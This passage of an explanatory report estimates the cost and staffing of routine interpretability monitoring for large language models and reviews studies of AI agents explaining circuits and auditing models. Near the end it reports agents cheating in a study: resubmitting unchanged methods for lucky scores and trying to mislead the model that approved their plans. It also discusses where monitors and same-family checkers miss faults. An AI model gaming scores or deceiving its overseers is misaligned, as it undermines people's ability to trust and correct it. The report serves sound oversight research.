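Qwen3-32B, one of the models in which Cammarata studied neurons, is a useful size for an estimate. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The estimate assumes 64 layers, a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide and 25,600 neurons per layer. *Qwen-Scope* gives the same number of layers and the same residual stream width for Qwen3.5-27B, so the storage and dictionary figures apply to that model too.

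Storing the residual stream after every layer takes

*tokens × layers × width × bytes per number*

With two bytes per number, a billion tokens take 10⁹ × 64 × 5,120 × 2 bytes, or about 655 terabytes. Eight billion tokens, the usual amount in Gemma Scope, take about 5.2 petabytes.

Training a dictionary takes about

*12 × width × dictionary size × tokens*

operations. For every token, the encoder and decoder each need one multiplication and one addition for each pairing of a dictionary entry with a number in the stream, which makes four operations. Training takes about three times as much as simply running the autoencoder, because it also has to work out how to adjust the weights. With a million entries and 8 billion tokens, one layer needs about 5 × 10²⁰ operations and all 64 need about 3 × 10²². That is about half of what Gemma Scope used, if GPT-3 took the usual estimate of 3 × 10²³. Software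 that skips inactive entries could remove up to about five-sixths of the work.

Training a language model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Assuming Qwen3-32B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A million-entry dictionary for every layer would therefore add less than half a percent to that total.

Labelling is harder to price. The model would have 64 × 25,600, or about 1.6 million, neurons and twice as many neuron poles. The assumed prices per label are one cent for a single request to a cheap language model and one dollar for an AI agent that also runs experiments on the neuron. The table's other assumptions are $3 per GPU-hour, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, and $20 per terabyte of storage per month.

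| One-off cost for Qwen3-32B | Amount | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 8 billion tokens | About 1,300 GPU-hours | $4,000 |
| Storing them for a month | 5.2 petabytes | $105,000 |
| Training 64 dictionaries | About 22,000 GPU-hours | $65,000 |
| Labelling 3.3 million neuron poles | 1 cent or $1 each | $33,000 or $3.3 million |
| Labelling 64 million dictionary entries | 1 cent or $1 each | $640,000 or $64 million |

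The recording figure is based on the speed Goodfire measured on Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses a similar amount of computation per token. Writing 64 layers to disk instead of one would slow recording. Nobody would need every item, since labelling neurons requires no dictionaries.

Labelling could easily cost more than all the computing for the dictionaries. Writing descriptions only from the text that activates a neuron is cheaper, but it may not be worth the saving, because these descriptions often leave out how the neuron affects the output.

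Routine use may not require storing activations. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as generating them again, and they expected this to hold in general. At the rental prices assumed here, generating them again costs less than storing them, provided all 64 dictionaries learn from the same pass through the model. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to retrain autoencoders with different settings, which would matter less in routine use. They acknowledged that generating activations as needed makes more sense when the settings are known in advance. Doing so would also avoid the need for fast disk reads, which exceeded a gibibyte per second when training just one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B.

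### Running costs

Running Qwen3-32B takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, or about 64 billion operations per token. The amount of computing needed to monitor it depends mainly on how much the tool computes at each position and how often it runs.

| Tool | Added operations per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all 64 layers | 0.0007 billion | 0.001% |
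| J-lens at one layer | 1.6 billion | 2.5% |
| Million-entry dictionary at one layer | 10 billion | 16% |
| Million-entry dictionary at all 64 layers | 655 billion | About 1,000% |
| Verbaliser on one token in 1,000 | 19 billion | 30% |

The J-lens figure assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and it would be much lower if engineers looked for only a short list of words. The dictionary figures cover only the encoder, which is enough to see which entries are active. The verbaliser figure assumes that a copy of the model writes 300 tokens about each activation and ignores the short prompt.

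Running a probe on all traffic takes almost no extra computing, so nearly all the computing used by a system like Anthropic's two-stage classifier goes to the larger model that checks what the probe flags. Running a verbaliser on all traffic would multiply the computing needed to serve the model by about 300. Developers can reduce this as much as they like by sampling, but sampling misses most rare events. If one activation in 100,000 shows signs of a problem and the verbaliser reads one in 1,000, it will miss 99.9% of those activations. Using a probe to select what the verbaliser reads makes more sense, but this only works for problems the probe can detect.

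A full set of dictionaries for Qwen3-32B would have about 655 billion parameters, some 20 times as many as the model, and running it on live traffic would take ten times as much computing as the product it monitored. A developer could instead keep the dictionary for one middle layer, or only the encoder weights for a few hundred chosen entries, which would take little more computing than a set of probes. Those entries would be enough to watch for known concepts, but not to notice new ones.

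### What grows fastest in a trillion-parameter model

Recording a trillion-parameter model may not take much more computing or storage than recording Qwen3-32B, even though it has about thirty times as many parameters. According to AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025), Kimi K2 activates only 32 billion parameters at a time, so processing a token takes about as much calculation as in Qwen3-32B. Its activations aren't much bigger. Goodfire's 33 terabytes come to about 11,000 bytes per token at one layer after compression, compared with 10,240 uncompressed in the worked example.

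The cost of labelling neurons grows with a model's total size, because a mixture of experts has many neurons that are idle on any given token but still need labels. In most recent models, each neuron has about three weights for every number in the residual stream. If the stream is assumed to be 7,000 numbers wide, a trillion-parameter model would have roughly 48 million neurons, or 95 million poles at two per neuron. Labelling every pole would cost about $1 million at a cent each and $95 million at a dollar each.

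The computing needed to train dictionaries grows fastest if their size has to keep pace with the number of concepts the model represents. Templeton and colleagues, studying Claude 3 Sonnet, reasoned that an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it. Larger dictionaries add rarer concepts, so the text needed should rise in proportion to the number of entries. Computing depends on entries multiplied by tokens, so it would rise with the square of the dictionary's size. The team's experiments roughly agree, since the best way to use more computing was to increase both entries and tokens, with entries growing slightly faster.

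Applying this rule to Qwen3-32B, from the starting point of a million entries and 8 billion tokens, gives:

| Entries per layer | Tokens | Operations for 64 layers | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 billion | 3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 80 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| 100 million | 800 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 45 times |
| 1 billion | 8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 4,500 times |

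At the prices assumed earlier, the last row would cost about $65 billion. The costs of recording, storage and labelling grow only in proportion to the number of tokens or entries, so even labelling would eventually be a small part of the total.

### Nobody knows which row is enough

By the rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has only about an even chance of getting its own entry, even with a billion entries. They had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained and did not know how to tell when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. The table suggests why they considered the amount of computing needed for a complete set untenable, although they did not publish their calculation.

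The rule may overstate what a complete description needs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent a specific thing by combining general features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", so the dictionary would not need a separate entry for the city. If most rare concepts work like this, a much smaller dictionary might capture them, but people would have to recognise the important combinations.

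Better algorithms could also reduce the estimates in the table. Templeton and colleagues suggested splitting the dictionary into parts and using only some of them on each token, as a mixture of experts does, or using gradients to learn rare features from less text. A five- or tenfold saving wouldn't help much in the bottom row, but it would help if computing no longer grew with the square of the dictionary's size. If a billion-entry dictionary could learn from 8 billion tokens, it would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 4.5 times as many as training the model.

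Without a target, projects choose very different budgets. Someone who wanted to speed up Qwen3.8-27B on programming tasks trained an autoencoder with 41,000 entries for each of the model's 64 layers, using only 110 million tokens of code. By the formula above, that took about 1,800 times less computing than the worked example. The resulting suite, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, serves its purpose with little computing, but its notes report that an earlier version, trained on only 50 million tokens, did better on the model's reasoning text. The extra training on code seems to have made the autoencoders worse at handling that text.

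Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for small models and that a model the size of Kimi K2 needs billions. Gemma Scope used billions of tokens on a model with 2 billion parameters. Both choices may be reasonable, because a team looking for a few common concepts can stop early, while a team trying to rule out a dangerous concept has no clear stopping point, however much it spends.

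### Reusing the tools on the next checkpoint

A dictionary describes the activations of one layer in one version of a model. Researchers train it on a frozen model, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), but developers keep changing their models. If every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) needed new dictionaries, a developer examining 20 checkpoints before a release would have to train and label dictionaries 20 times.

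The evidence that autoencoders can be reused across checkpoints of the same model is fairly encouraging. Lieberum and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and used them to reconstruct activations from the chat version as it wrote 1,024 responses. They compared these with autoencoders trained on the chat version itself. Replacing the real activations with either reconstruction made the model's predictions worse by almost the same amount, so for this purpose the base model's autoencoders were nearly as good as the chat model's.

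The old dictionaries did less well on reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If that is right, average prediction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary is safe to reuse in an audit. An auditor comparing two checkpoints mainly wants to know what the training added, which is what an old dictionary is most likely to lack.

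A compromise is to update the old dictionary. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues further trained each base model's autoencoders on responses from the chat version. They report that this speeds up training and produces dictionaries directly comparable with the originals, though they don't say how much less computing it took. Starting from single-layer autoencoders also helped them build tools that span several layers. The labels would also need checking, because an entry can keep roughly the same direction while the model begins to use it for something else.

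Other tools are easier to carry over to a new model. Retraining a probe takes very little computing once engineers have labelled examples, and Anthropic's verbalisers seem to work across versions of the same model.

A model trained from scratch needs new dictionaries, because its activations are arranged differently from those of the old model. The Qwen team trained separate dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after K2. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Anyone who had trained and labelled a full set of dictionaries for K2 would have had about a year to use them before starting again on a model nearly three times as large.

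## How many people would it need, and can AI agents do the work?

Finding and training people who can read an attribution graph or track down a hidden flaw takes far longer than renting more computing power, which developers can do within days. The available counts of such people are rough and more than a year old. In June 2024, Anthropic counted 18 people on its interpretability team and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he and Been Kim run separate interpretability teams at Google DeepMind.

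The figures for the whole field are guesses. Eric Ho of Goodfire put the number of full-time interpretability researchers worldwide at fewer than 150 in 2025, while the host of the 80,000 Hours interview spoke of "potentially hundreds" of people. Both could be right if many of those people work on it part-time. A LessWrong post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), listed the known organisations, estimated the staff at each, and arrived at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety of all kinds, up from about 300 in 2022. If Ho is right, interpretability researchers would make up at most a quarter of that total, although some of them study models of genomes or other scientific data and may not count as safety researchers.

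### Four kinds of job

A routine programme would need infrastructure engineers, method researchers, investigators and independent checkers.

Infrastructure engineers build the systems that record activations and prepare them for people or models to read. To label a dictionary entry, for example, someone needs to see text that activates it to different degrees. Anthropic searched 100 million tokens for examples for millions of entries, which was too much for a single job, so its engineers split the search into many. The next step required the activations around each example, which were scattered across the whole dataset. The engineers added another pass through the data to collect the activations for each group of entries in one file.

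Once engineers have solved a problem like shuffling activations, they may not need many more staff as models grow. Anthropic's method can shuffle a petabyte in three passes and 100 petabytes in four. Google DeepMind needed about 100 petabytes of storage for Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of autoencoders.

Method researchers adapt interpretability tools to new kinds of model and decide which tools work well enough to use. At Anthropic, staff often switched between this job and engineering. The team put little work into infrastructure for an idea until the idea had shown some success, because many ideas fail.

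Investigators use the tools to explain a particular model's behaviour. Independent checkers repeat some of that work without seeing the investigators' conclusions. The checkers also maintain a collection of models with known flaws and models known to be honest, to measure how often the tools miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. The lack of such a collection hampered the team in the UK game on deliberate underperformance.

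### A staffing estimate

Suppose an investigator needs two hours to read, label and test the attribution graph for one prompt. Tracing 1,000 prompts would then take 2,000 hours, or about one person-year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A developer that releases four models a year and traces 1,000 prompts for each might need the following staff:

| Job | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
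| Investigators | 4,000 prompts a year at two hours each | 4 |
| Independent checkers | Repeat one trace in four, and maintain the test models | 2 |
| Infrastructure engineers | A guess, equal to the number of senior engineers Anthropic wanted to add in 2024 | 5 |
| Method researchers | A guess of one for each release | 4 |

That makes 15 people. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic recently paid experienced safety researchers for a study, they would cost about $4.5 million a year. A large developer could easily afford this, though by Ho's guess they would be a tenth of the field.

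The estimate is probably too low. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they traced, so explaining 1,000 prompts per model could mean attempting 4,000, which would take 16 investigators instead of 4. Time is also short before a release. Four investigators would need about three months to trace 1,000 prompts, and finishing in four weeks would take 12 or 13. Anthropic allowed 24 hours for its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Tracing 1,000 prompts in that time would take 250 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

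Even 1,000 prompts cover very little of what a model does. If a fault appears on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Investigators would therefore need a less laborious method, such as a probe or a behavioural test, to choose which prompts to examine.

How long a broader investigation takes is even harder to predict. According to Nanda, a team member in New York used a sparse autoencoder to find the hidden goal in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The UK team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three of them.

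### How well agents explain circuits

AI agents could reduce the number of human investigators needed. Language models already write most neuron labels, and agents ran experiments on neurons for Cammarata's audits. Analyzing circuits is a harder test for agents because they have to work out what each component contributes to a task.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. The programs revealed the correct role of each of the 163 components. The agent received the circuit and a few examples of the task, then worked through the components one at a time:

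1. Write and run code to observe the component's activations or attention.
2. Propose a hypothesis about what it does.
3. Change the component's activations to test the hypothesis.
4. If the test refutes the hypothesis, try again, up to three times in all.
5. After finishing every component, sort them into five categories and describe the whole task.

Khan and colleagues ran the agent on four language models. They also tried three of these on a real circuit from Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers:

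| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly identified | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| API cost per small circuit | $1.76 | $0.40 | $0.92 | Self-hosted |
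| Correct roles in Llama 3 8B, out of 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 | Not tested |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always picked the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The description scores better show whether an agent understood a component, and the best was only 0.59. Two language models scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two scores. These scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample.

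The three commercial models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed, often because of simple mistakes such as combining arrays with mismatched shapes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker. Better software tools and more capable models should reduce coding errors.

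A badly designed test is more dangerous than a crash because it can produce a convincing result. One small transformer calculated the running fraction of tokens that were "x". For the input "c, x, a", an MLP marked the tokens 0, 1 and 0, and an attention head averaged the marks with equal weight to get 1/3. The agent correctly said that the head calculated the fraction, but wrongly claimed that it attended mainly to the "x" tokens. To test this claim, the agent planned to replace the head's output with an average value and see whether the fraction changed. The fraction would change whether the head attended mainly to the "x" tokens or equally to all of them, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

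Gemini did best at identifying tasks in the small circuits but got only one role right in Llama 3 8B. The real circuit included components that looked important through the logit lens but had little or no effect when removed. Gemini often took logit lens evidence as proof of a causal role. Ten components in one model is a very small sample, but the result shows that scores on small circuits can be poor predictors of performance on a real one.

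Claude handled one difficult component well. It first guessed that an attention head was a main route for the third number, but removing the head didn't reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, removed two other heads that carried the same number, and found that the first head now mattered. A researcher who tested each head only by itself would have missed its role.

In all these tests, researchers had already identified the circuit, so the API cost covers only explaining it, not finding it or checking the agent's answer.

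### Right answers without the right evidence

An agent can sometimes describe a circuit correctly without investigating it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without requiring it to follow their steps. It correctly identified as many tasks as their own agent did using the same Claude model. But it changed the studied model's activations to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

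The agent may also remember the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, did fairly well but usually didn't fully match the experts. One of the six was a famous GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, Claude listed specific attention heads and their published roles. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also remembered this circuit.

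Haklay and colleagues scrambled part of the agent's experimental results to test whether it was only reciting from memory. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% was scrambled, so the agent did use the evidence. Accuracy hardly fell with less scrambling, possibly because the agent could still see the pattern or was filling the gaps from memory.

Giving the agent more independence didn't consistently improve its scores. It used its tools about 14 times per component on average, but a model that was given a fixed set of results and answered in one pass scored about as well. The agent's experiments may have added little, or the scoring may not have captured what they added, because it was based only on the final answer. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation because the agent devised sensible new prompts to test its ideas.

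The experts' answers were not always reliable either. One published analysis described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported that result would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped similar heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent had found some real structure, but even the experts' groups were not very distinct. The test also can't show whether a group's description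 is correct.

### Agents that audit and repair models

Agents already do much of the work in audits, though in the AuditBench tests by Sheshadri and colleagues they did best with black-box tools.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Groups of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small open models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while human researchers cost $150 an hour. The agents' best methods outperformed the best human ideas on all seven faults that people had worked on, but the people could not refine their ideas after seeing results.

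This is impressive, but it is mostly not evidence about interpretability, because the benchmarks scored how the models behaved and the agents didn't have to explain anything. The main internal technique was editing the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, which other researchers had published in 2024. The agents combined it with safety training for jailbreaks. The study therefore shows that agents can use a known internal method when they have a reliable score for whether it worked, but there is no such score for an explanation of a new model.

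### Why checking becomes the scarce task

In Khan and colleagues' study, the commercial models cost about 20 to 90 cents per component. If a person paid $150 an hour spent half an hour checking each explanation, each check would cost $75, at least 80 times as much as the explanation. For 10,000 components, the agent would cost at most about $9,000, while checking all its work would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000.

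Whether agents reduce the staff needed depends on how quickly people can check their work. The staffing estimate assumes four investigators divide 4,000 prompts between them and spend two hours on each. If an agent did the tracing and a person could check each result in 15 minutes, one person working half-time would be enough. But if the checker had to repeat the experiments to find mistakes like the one about the "x" tokens, agents would save little or no staff time.

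Checkers can estimate an agent's overall error rate to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 explanations, whether the agent wrote 10,000 or 10 million. That may be enough when people use the explanations as leads, but it isn't enough to rule out a dangerous mechanism, because checkers still won't know which of the remaining explanations are wrong.

A second AI model could check the rest, but it may share the first one's faults. Suppose an agent gets 2,000 of 10,000 explanations wrong. A checker that misses 20% of those errors would leave 400 uncaught. A checker from the same model family that makes similar mistakes might miss 80% and leave 1,600, and its approval would make the explanations look more reliable. In parts of Anthropic's release audits, models from the same family did both the original work and the checking.

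Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), but the final reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. This would be a serious problem for research on sparse autoencoders, where the best-scoring design on some tests changes with the random seed. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the model that approved its plans.

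Some safeguards reduce the work for human checkers. Chen and colleagues made agents describe each method before seeing its results and did not let them change the description afterwards. A separate evaluator tested the trained models on data that the agents could not see. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. Circuits with known answers, like those of Khan and colleagues, can also reveal an agent's error rate, though Gemini's poor result in Llama 3 8B is a reason to include realistic circuits. People would still have to build new tests regularly, because published answers can end up in the next model's training data.

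### What more money would buy

Public appeals for more resources are mostly for people and time. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and called for many more academic and independent researchers. He thought the field suited them because much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of computing power, and he especially encouraged neuroscientists to join. Ho asked for "radically more investment, energy, and talent" but didn't name a sum.

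University research draws on many funders. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge the Israel Science Foundation, the European Union, two US defence research agencies, IBM, Hyundai and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, among others. Khan and colleagues thank the Foresight Institute and the US National Science Foundation. The acknowledgements don't give amounts.

Amodei also wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making such tests compulsory for now because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. Disclosure costs little and would let outsiders compare methods, but it wouldn't fund checks of the results.

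His most ambitious proposal was to gain time by controlling chip exports to China. He believed well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems. This depends on companies agreeing to slow down once they have the lead. Extra time would also help much more with the engineering, where progress is fairly predictable, than with the scientific problems, where nobody knows how long a solution will take.

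Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want the field to have fewer resources, would object that more staff would only produce more unusable explanations. The studies of agents make part of this objection more pressing, since explanations are becoming very easy to produce. They also suggest that new money would be better spent on independent teams that build realistic models with known flaws and measure how often people and agents get the answer wrong than on producing more explanations.
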